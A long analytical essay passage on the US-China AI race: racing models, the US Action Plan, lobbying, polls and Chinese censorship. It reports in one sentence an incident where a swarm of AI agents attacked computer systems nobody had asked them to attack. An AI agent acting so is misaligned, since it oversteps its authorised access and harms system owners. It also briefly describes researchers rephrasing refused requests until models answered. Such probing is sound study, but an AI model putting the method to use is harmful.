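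Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs drones and cyber defences to match China's. But Bauschard objects to the argument that China could dominate the democracies because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI. In competitive debating, Bauschard writes, this would be "an incomplete link chain", because it leaves out what the lead is in, how big it is and how long it lasts. A higher place on a leaderboard wouldn't be a serious advantage, but a Chinese system that could attack American weapons in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair would be. Even AI-driven drones depend on minerals, factories and trained units as well as software.

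Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient tool of governments whenever China comes up. This is partly unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei allows that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI and that, if they didn't, China could use it to dominate. Amodei's description of American companies as "carefully preventing" such risks is harder to defend. His essay was prompted partly by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he admits in it that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

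Before people use "we must beat China" as a reason to hurry towards unsafe systems, Bauschard wants someone to explain what winning would mean and whether the race would destroy the world it is supposed to protect. This is nearly the same as the conclusion of the four-step argument.

In the most recent version, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) think "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They compared how the US government, Chinese state media and ordinary users of Reddit and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu talked about DeepSeek, and found that talk of a race helps to create the facts that people then cite as proof of it. American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek did well with it. American officials took this as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed. A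 study of what people wrote can't measure how much this loop drives policy. But if Liu and Widder are right, the loop may help explain why people seldom ask about aims, since each turn produces a new argument about who is ahead.

### What a lead is good for

Defenders of the race who give specific reasons mostly accept that a lead is valuable for what it makes possible or prevents. Senator Chris Coons, quoted in Elgan's *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (2026), wants to win so that China can't strengthen its weapons and step up its cyberattacks on American industry. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies should lead so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is the exception, since it gives no purpose beyond winning.

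National pride is a weak reason for running a race that might end in a war. A person could still want a lead for its own sake out of pride, which was a large part of the case for landing on the moon.

A country might also reasonably want a lead because it can't foresee what it will need, just as people save money without knowing what they will buy in ten years. This is a good objection to anyone who demands a complete plan for using the lead. But savings can be kept until they are needed, whereas the American lead in models is only about half a year, and a government that hadn't thought about how to use it could easily take that long to decide. Pursuing a lead can also increase the risk of losing everything, which saving money usually doesn't.

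Power may also be harder to use than it looks. In an analysis for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz Bagiński points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still couldn't remake those countries as it wanted. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. Modern states could conquer the island, but not in a way they would consider morally acceptable. Bagiński concedes that the example is limited because anyone would have little to gain there, but a winner that hoped to spread its values by being stronger would face a similar problem on a much larger scale.

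The value of a slowdown, like that of a lead, depends on what people use it for. In 2023, when a pause was first proposed, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models were so weak that studying their risks would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how to align AI (make it act as people intend).

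So premise 1 still holds, though it requires less than some critics suppose. A government needs a rough idea of what its lead is for, but it can leave the details until later.

### Three dangers of racing

If the only possible outcomes were an American win and a Chinese win, anyone who preferred an American win should race, even if the society that followed were mediocre. Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that racing has three dangers, each of which makes the choice harder.

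At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and the United States could be overtaken. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly trying to get there first, but American talk of a race might persuade it to try, creating the competitor the United States feared. This danger is smaller if China is going to race anyway.

A race could also start a war. As armed forces automate, leaders have less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Because neither side can easily tell who is ahead, both might enter a conflict expecting to win. And a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt this last possibility. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and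 it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and war could already break out over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

The danger that Rendall and colleagues consider new is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them. Unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so racers have a reason to skip precautions. They also have less time to study what they have built. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, doubling the speed of development halves the time safety researchers have to work with systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. An AI could harm people without hating them if it pursued some other goal and used up resources they need, much as the builders of a dam flood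 an anthill.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay helped make AGI part of the race, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on safety, while a country in a close contest could not. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't attack first and that the American government would choose to spend its lead on safety. They also worry that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. If they are right, this bears directly on premise 2, because an American victory could lead to the kind of society Americans were racing to avoid.

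Many companies are hurrying, but that doesn't show that hurrying is wise. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities racing their enemies to haul wooden horses through their own gates, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't give a city a reason to bring in the biggest horse itself.

### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

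The risk a competitor will accept depends on how much it minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this with a simple mathematical model. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

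A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The easiest case to solve is the one where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If every team chooses the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first is worth se more to it than letting another team do so. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

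se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this value is above 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when e is 1, 44% when e is 0.9, 29% when e is 0.7, and zero when e is 0.5. The technology is the same in all four cases, which differ only in how the teams feel about losing.

If instead all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a bigger lead does increase safety. But greater enmity reduces the safety that a given lead provides. A lead of 0.35 gives a safety level of 50% when e is 0.7 and only 39% when e is 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that shared knowledge also makes the race more dangerous overall. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, it raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader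 that knows a rival is close behind will take fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. Their appetite for risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on how they had started, what their opponent did and how much they feared falling behind. These results may not carry over to governments, which have advisers, rivals they have studied for decades, and more to lose.

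In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every successful project scores 1, whatever its owners do with it, so the model cannot represent a winner who goes on to build a bad society. Testing premise 2 would require scoring successful projects differently according to the society the winner builds.

### When racing pays

This example uses invented numbers. A disaster is worth 0 and a rival's win is worth 0.3. One's own win is worth 1 if a good society follows and 0.3 if it doesn't. Holding back gives a 10% chance of disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 50% chance of winning. Racing raises the chance of disaster to 20% and the chance of winning, if there is no disaster, to 70%.

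Call the probability that a good society follows victory g. The expected value of victory, V, is then

V = g × 1 + (1 − g) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7g

and the two choices are worth

Holding back: 0.9 × (0.5V + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45V + 0.135

Racing: 0.8 × (0.7V + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56V + 0.072

Racing is better only when 0.11V is greater than 0.063, so V must be above 0.573. This requires g, the probability that a good society follows victory, to be above about 0.39.

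Racing takes 21 percentage points of probability away from a rival's win (45% down to 24%). Victory gets 11 of them and disaster gets the other 10. It is a good trade only if victory is worth nearly twice as much as a rival's win, so the answer depends heavily on how bad a rival's win would be:

| Value of a rival's win | Chance of a good society needed for racing to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | None: racing always pays |
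| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 39% |
| 0.4 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 0.6 | Racing never pays |

At 0.1, racing is worthwhile even if victory is certain to lead to a bad society, because a bad American society still has a value of 0.3 in the table, three times that of a rival's win. Someone who valued both outcomes at 0.1 would need a 10% chance of a good society to justify racing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view appears to lie beyond the top row of the table. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said in September, in a remark that Elgan quotes, adding that nothing else would then matter. Taken literally, this gives a Chinese win a value of zero. Holding back is then worth 0.45V and racing 0.56V, so racing is better whatever society comes afterwards. A person with these values should race even if racing raised the chance of disaster to 35%. Rendall and colleagues quote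 a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. What the winner would build always affects how much a lead is worth, but on these odds it affects the decision to race only if a rival's win is worth between about 0.16 and 0.52. Many people who disagree about racing may be disagreeing about what life would be like after a Chinese win.

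The example leaves out a great deal, including China's response. If American racing makes China race too, the chance of winning might fall back to 50% while the chance of disaster stayed at 20% or rose. If China would race whatever America did, holding back would be a worse choice than the example suggests.

It also treats the risk of disaster as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking about AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. Small changes in that risk matter a lot. With a rival's win back at 0.3, if careful racing raised the chance of disaster only to 15%, racing would be worthwhile with a 15% chance of a good society. Above a 26% chance of disaster, racing wouldn't be worthwhile even if a good society were certain to follow.

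The example also leaves out time, which counts in favour of speed. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The example doesn't count the harm of waiting for cures or of a war that stops short of disaster, and it doesn't allow for both countries sharing the lead. It also doesn't specify whose values the numbers represent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that it is morally right. The second claim requires that the country's victory be much better for the world. An American and a Brazilian might agree on every probability and still assign different values to the outcomes.

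Finally, the race could change the society that follows it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing encourages secrecy, while the public needs openness to hold anyone to account. Suppose the chance of a good society is 60% if America holds back. Racing is slightly better, at 0.475 to 0.459, if it leaves that chance unchanged, but holding back is better if the secrecy and haste of the race lower it to 55%.

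Even people for whom racing is always the better choice have a reason to care what kind of society the winner builds. If a rival's win is worth only 0.1 and there is a 50% chance of a good society, racing adds about 0.05 to the expected value. Raising that chance to 63% would add about as much again, without any extra risk of disaster.

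## How much attention the aims receive

Raising the chance of a good society takes deliberate effort, and whether the people in charge are making that effort is a question of fact. Premise 3 is also a factual claim, namely that American debate gives far less attention to what the winner would build than to getting ahead. Critics often confuse the claim that nobody discusses the aims with the claim that people discuss them without affecting policy. One good essay about life with AI would refute the first claim, but the second could be true even if there were thousands of such essays.

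An aim influences policy when officials fund it, set a target for it, or keep to it even though it slows them down. Official texts, budgets, hearings and lobbying can show whether that happens, while opinion polls can show only whether the public shares its government's priorities.

The suspicion that published aims count for little predates ChatGPT. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff evaluated the guidelines for ethical AI, of which there were already many. Hagendorff wrote that the AI race stood "in stark contrast" to the idea of developing AI for people, and that the race had "long since established itself" in practice and in less public discussions.

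### The Action Plan's 103 actions

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to write a plan for sustaining American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Dominance is a means here, and flourishing is listed first among the ends. Six months later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presented flourishing as a predicted result instead of a purpose, saying that winning the race "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing".

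The introduction describes this golden age at some length, including new materials, medicines and sources of energy, new forms of education and media, and advances in mathematics and art. It also promises that American workers and their families will gain from AI, which will complement their work and not replace it. After the introduction, the phrase "human flourishing" does not appear again, and the verb "flourish" appears twice, once about private-sector innovation and once about free speech.

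Most of the plan consists of recommended actions for federal agencies. There are 103 of them, and grouping them by the headings they appear under gives this picture:

| Main purpose | Actions |
|---|---|
| Understanding and testing AI, and guarding against attacks, failures and biological threats | 23 |
| Cutting regulation, speeding up permits, expanding the grid and restoring chipmaking | 18 |
| Getting businesses, factories and government agencies to use AI | 12 |
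| Science and scientific data | 10 |
| Exports, export controls and diplomacy | 9 |
| Military use, secure data centers and protection against theft | 8 |
| Helping workers whose jobs AI changes | 6 |
| Training people to build and run AI infrastructure | 6 |
| Open models and researchers' access to compute | 5 |
| Free speech and ideological bias | 3 |
| Fake evidence in court | 3 |

The largest group of actions concerns safety in a broad sense, so the plan is more than a race. The ten actions on science could also speed up the development of new medicines, which would count as flourishing. The numbers are only a rough guide, because a twice-yearly meeting and stabilizing the national electricity grid each count as one action.

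The six actions for workers whose jobs AI changes are modest. Under the plan, agencies would favour AI skills when they spend existing education money, help employers pay for AI training tax-free, and study the labor market with data they already collect. They would also set up a research hub, pay for retraining out of "available discretionary funding" and run pilot programs under existing laws. These steps would help people change jobs or help officials understand what is happening to workers. But the plan has no target for wages or employment, and nothing about dividing the income from AI or helping people who retrain and still can't find work. A president can't appropriate money, and most of the plan's other actions have no budget either.

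The promise that AI won't replace workers is hard to reconcile with the plan's instructions to the Pentagon. The Pentagon should list tasks to automate and, once AI can do one of them, permanently switch that task to AI "as quickly as practicable". No contract, permit or subsidy in the plan depends on whether AI complements workers or replaces them.

The White House was willing to attach conditions for other purposes. Under the plan, the government would buy frontier language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias". This condition expresses an aim for how citizens should get their information, and it restricts American companies that are competing with China. On biosecurity, the plan would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their customers, and would enforce the rule instead of relying on "voluntary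 attestation". The plan's skill standards for data-center jobs, by contrast, are "voluntary guidance".

The executive orders that Trump signed on the day the plan came out show similar priorities. *AI Action Plan*, the White House's AI website, lists orders on exports of American AI, faster permits for data centers, and "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". None of these is about workers, although Trump had signed orders on AI education and skilled trades in April.

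In the White House's announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable", and David Sacks said the country must "center American workers and avoid Orwellian uses of AI". The plan itself mentions surveillance only once, in a complaint about Chinese companies' influence on international standards. A White House press release the next day collected praise from the technology industry, led by Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia. The AI website still puts global dominance first and a "Golden Age" second, without explaining how dominance would bring about the golden age.

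### What companies use the China argument for

Companies have helped keep attention on the race. The most relevant study on this is *When the chips are down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu retells many of the cases in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

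Some companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

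Other companies wanted government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, at least once in every proposal. One proposal would loosen copyright restrictions on AI training material. Whether AI companies have to pay authors partly determines who gets the income from AI, and OpenAI justified its proposal by pointing to China. Abiri reports that Anthropic and Google also invoked international competition in their comments. Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

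Companies have used China to argue for opposite policies on export controls. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China can't build powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. These views of what winning requires are incompatible, but both companies could expect a hearing by talking about winning. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* makes the same point, calling the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms".

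A collection of cases like this can't show how often companies relied on other arguments, or whether the Pentagon would have bought the same software anyway. Liu accepts that some people who make the argument believe it. Liu also discloses a conflict of interest, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research groups that shaped Biden's chip policy.

The argument was powerful inside the Biden administration too. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", and that officials had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. Changing the subject can also draw criticism. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy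 group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

### Four views of one chip

People other than officials and companies also talk this way. In their DeepSeek study, Shuxian Liu and Widder also identified the dominant way each of the four groups described the Nvidia chips behind R1.

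American officials and Chinese state media both treated the chip as a test of export controls but drew opposite lessons. Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users mostly connected the chip with Nvidia's share price.

Liu and Widder also looked at the belief that better AI requires ever more compute. DeepSeek had trained R1 with a small fraction of the compute that people assumed its American rivals needed. Officials could have responded by asking how many data centers the country needed, but they argued for building them faster.

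None of the four descriptions of the chip is about what people would do with a cheap and capable model. This is weak evidence that the aims also get little attention outside government, because the launch of a rival's product would prompt people to talk about who is ahead, and people who discuss chips online are not typical citizens. If Liu and Widder had studied discussions of layoffs or of AI in schools, they might have found many mentions of aims.

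### Legislatures and other governments

Congress has discussed values, often in national terms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one theme of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024. This is the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests simply by building AI. On this view, nobody has to choose the aims, because American technology already contains them. Sam Altman connected American values with lightly regulated AI by talking about small businesses. Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested that free-speech protections might cover some uses of AI, and another speaker warned against copying Chinese regulation.

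A Senate hearing in May 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race". Abiri quotes advice from the hearing that the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation" rather than to regulate as Europe does.

In October 2024, Aspen Digital and the British institute Chatham House brought together more than 50 senior policy figures in London and Washington to discuss competition with China. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) reports that much of the debate in both countries was about national security, trade, and research and development. The organisers held the meetings partly to broaden the discussion beyond these topics.

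The states offer better evidence that the aims do receive attention. *Regulating AI* (2026) examines reports by state AI committees, which considered who would benefit from AI, who would be at risk, what to do about the harms, and which values should guide their recommendations. It describes national policy, by contrast, as largely stalled. State committees can't decide what the country does with a lead over China, but their reports show that elected officials can discuss the aims when the race isn't the main subject.

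Other countries neglect the aims too. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) coded the goals in 74 national AI strategies. Economic goals such as "Become an AI Leader" and "Build Capacity" dominated in every year, while goals based on human rights were rare. Most governments want to be ahead in AI, including many that could never win a race with America or China, but they leave many of their other aims vague.

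China's government may be more explicit about what it wants AI to do, at least for the economy. Its AI+ Initiative focuses on spreading AI through industry and coping with an ageing population, according to Transformer, and doesn't mention AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Liu that the Communist Party has long asked how a technology can serve its economic, political and social goals in five years' time.

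### What Americans want

Several polls in September 2026 asked Americans about speed, safety and competition. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives more of its results. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a specific downside in one of its questions. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll with no named pollster, simply asked people to choose. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that mentioned the possibility of falling behind.

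| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 2,140 adults, September 24–28, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC (Ortutay and Sanders) | The same adults | Which goals are extremely or very important for the government? | About 80% each for human control of AI and protecting workers, about half for innovation, slightly fewer for competing with China |
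| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 30 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same adults | What should US AI companies do about pace? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters, September 15–16, margin of error 4 points | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
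| Politico (Goddard) | Americans, published September 16 | Is it acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Split |

Large majorities of the public accept slower AI development, but opinion divides when the question mentions falling behind other countries, even though 63% of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. So the China argument sways the public as well as Congress. It may be more effective because many people doubt that America has a safe lead. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* on a Pew survey in which more than a third of Americans saw China as the world leader in AI.

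The timing may also have affected the answers, since all of these September polls came within weeks of Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown and the news about rogue AI agents. But some of the worry predates those events. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

In the AP-NORC ranking, which bears most directly on the aims, protecting workers came far above competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave workers similar importance but differed more on competition with other countries. The ranking doesn't show what people would give up for workers, because respondents could call every goal important. None of these polls included a question about how the country should share the gains from AI. They show that Americans want protection for their jobs and human control of the technology, but not that they agree on what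 kind of society to build.

These preferences haven't had much effect on the White House. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) lists AI with the Iran war and tariffs among the issues on which Trump is at odds with voters. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. That could matter at elections, since 71% of respondents in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But neither party has gained much trust on the subject. In Labow's figures, 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% trust neither to do a good job.

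### Discussed, but seldom decisive

The aims do receive some attention. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes at length the cures, growth and better government that AI might bring, and also sets out a plan for democracies to stay ahead of their rivals. The Vatican published a lengthy note on AI and human dignity, *Antiqua et nova*, in January 2025. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over how studios could use AI. Sanders has proposed a shorter working week so that workers share in the gains.

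The claim that the aims don't steer policy is much closer to the truth but too broad. The White House has set firm conditions on AI for political neutrality and biosecurity, while for work and income it has mostly offered training and research. Premise 3 therefore holds best for the federal government and the companies that lobby it, and for questions about who works and who gets paid. It holds less well for state committees, and the public ranks its priorities quite differently.

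The aims may have so little influence partly because the people who care most about winning and those who care most about jobs expect different futures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts experts by what they think advanced AI will do. Those who think the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world write mainly about speeding up research, gaining a military advantage and neutralizing opponents. Unemployment and the concentration of wealth come up mainly among experts who expect AI to replace workers without overturning the balance of power. An official who agrees with the first group can easily regard the second group's worries as minor.

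The race doesn't consistently drive policy either. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government fully committed to racing would hardly have allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. A participant in Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* thought the race in America was more "a rationalization of policy" than the reason for most of it. If that is right, more essays about a good society won't change much by themselves, because profits and domestic politics would still determine many policies. For an aim to have an effect, someone would have to write it into contracts, budgets and laws, as the White House did with its opposition to ideological bias.

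Officials of both parties keep returning to one aim, preventing China from leading. If a Chinese lead would make people's lives much worse, preventing it is a serious answer to the question of what America should build, although critics of the race often treat it as a way of avoiding that question. Bessent took for granted that a Chinese lead would be that bad when he said there would be "no day after tomorrow."

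## What a Chinese lead would mean for how people live

About 1.4 billion people already live under the Chinese Communist Party, and they will continue to whichever country has the better models. People who argue that a Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one usually describe repression inside China, often accurately. That repression supports their argument only if a lead would make the Party's rule at home harsher than it would otherwise be, or extend some of that rule to people elsewhere.

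### The society Beijing describes

The State Council's 2017 plan alarmed American readers with its deadlines, but much of it concerns ordinary life. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) includes a part on building "a safe and convenient intelligent society". AI would take over repetitive and dangerous work, fit lessons to each learner, help doctors read scans and monitor the health of old people at home. Courts would use it to analyse cases, and the police would use it to improve video analysis and biometric identification. The drafters also hoped AI would "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", so that officials could act early and keep society stable. They apparently saw little conflict between caring for people and watching them, although they did list privacy violations among the risks.

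The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which set out the "AI Plus" policy that August, added targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and an adoption rate above 90% by 2030. It also set 2035 as the date by which China should have fully entered a "smart society". The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) translates this term as "intelligent society", the phrase used in 2017.

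The policy covers daily life more fully than most American plans. It directs officials to use AI to assess which jobs are at risk, steer money towards fields that create work, and put AI first into jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. It also calls for AI to help with childcare, disability and loneliness. Under "governance", AI is to give the police early warnings and identify information online. Everyone is supposed to share in the benefits, but the policy's two percentage targets measure only use, and the State Council set no comparable target for how the income is shared.

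China also regulates what models may write. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how officials enforce this. A company whose service could shape public opinion or help people mobilise must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. The internet regulator then audits how models handle politically sensitive questions. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it got companies to block such content more accurately.

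The Party also regards AI as a danger to itself. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of threats, which *Why China Will Rule AI* (Gardels, 2026) reproduces in part. At the top are "hostile forces" that use deepfakes and automated trolls to spread rumours and stir up anger, in a country where more than 500 million people now use AI products. The translator David Cowhig notes in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that China plans to advance on every front anyway.

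### Surveillance, censorship and work in practice

China built its surveillance state well before modern AI. Nicholas Bequelin, a former Asia director at Amnesty International, writes in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* that the authorities put up cameras across the country in the 1990s and soon afterwards built the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Under Xi Jinping, officials have divided neighbourhoods into small blocks of housing and watch each one through cameras, police databases and residents' committees. The worst abuses are in Xinjiang. By some estimates, a campaign that began there in 2016 put up to a tenth of the region's 11 million non-Han people in detention camps. Police combined facial recognition, phone tracking and mass collection of biometric data, and used an algorithm to sort people for prison, indoctrination or further surveillance.

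The American lead in AI didn't stop China from doing all this. Better AI would still help the police, because cameras record far more than officers can watch. But the police only need models that are good enough for the job, and at the present gap Chinese companies can supply models as good as last year's American ones, whichever country leads.

Many Chinese people appear to accept surveillance cameras. Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, cite a survey in which 39% wanted the same number in their community and 38% wanted more. People who live under surveillance have reason to be careful with pollsters, so real support may be lower.

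Bequelin thinks the difference between China and the United States is increasingly "one of proportion rather than kind". American police search for faces in huge collections of photographs, the Department of Government Efficiency has mined federal databases, and officials have asked technology companies for details of people who criticised immigration agents online. These practices are a good reason not to assume an American victory would bring liberty. Still, proportion matters a great deal when China has put up to a million people in camps, and Bequelin's own account of Xinjiang is probably the best evidence against treating the two countries as nearly alike.

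Pan and Xu measured censorship in Chinese models by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no American model refused more than 3%. Some replies were false. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

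The gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between countries. If Chinese models had simply learned from a censored internet, they should have behaved much better in English. The difference between countries also shrank on less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. But three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that their findings don't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

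Gardels argues that China's political system may be better at controlling AI, because the Party can impose its will while open societies debate. Chinese officials, he says, understand "alignment" as alignment with the Party. But making a model avoid forbidden subjects may do little to keep it under control. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took political requests that models had refused and rephrased them until the models answered some. In these preliminary tests, the models that refused most often weren't the hardest to get around.

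China protects workers from layoffs better than the United States does, at least in law. A graphic designer in Guangzhou, whom the court named only as Wei, lost his job after AI took over his work. His employer paid him 41,000 yuan (about $6,000), and the courts ordered it to pay another 35,000 because the dismissal was illegal (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). The judge wrote that companies should offer retraining or another position before dismissing anyone. A court in Hangzhou also ruled for a tech worker whose company had replaced him with AI (OPB, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026). In the United States, employers in every state but one can dismiss people for almost any reason (Quartz, 2026).

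How much the Chinese rulings help is less clear. Eli Friedman, a Cornell professor who studies Chinese labor, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its labor laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. The Hangzhou worker won his case but is 35, which many Chinese tech companies consider too old. Nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find work in June. Workers also can't press for more through independent unions, which the Party has consistently refused to allow. Quartz suggests that Beijing dislikes mass layoffs partly because they threaten stability, which is also why it uses surveillance cameras.

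### What each country is trying to do

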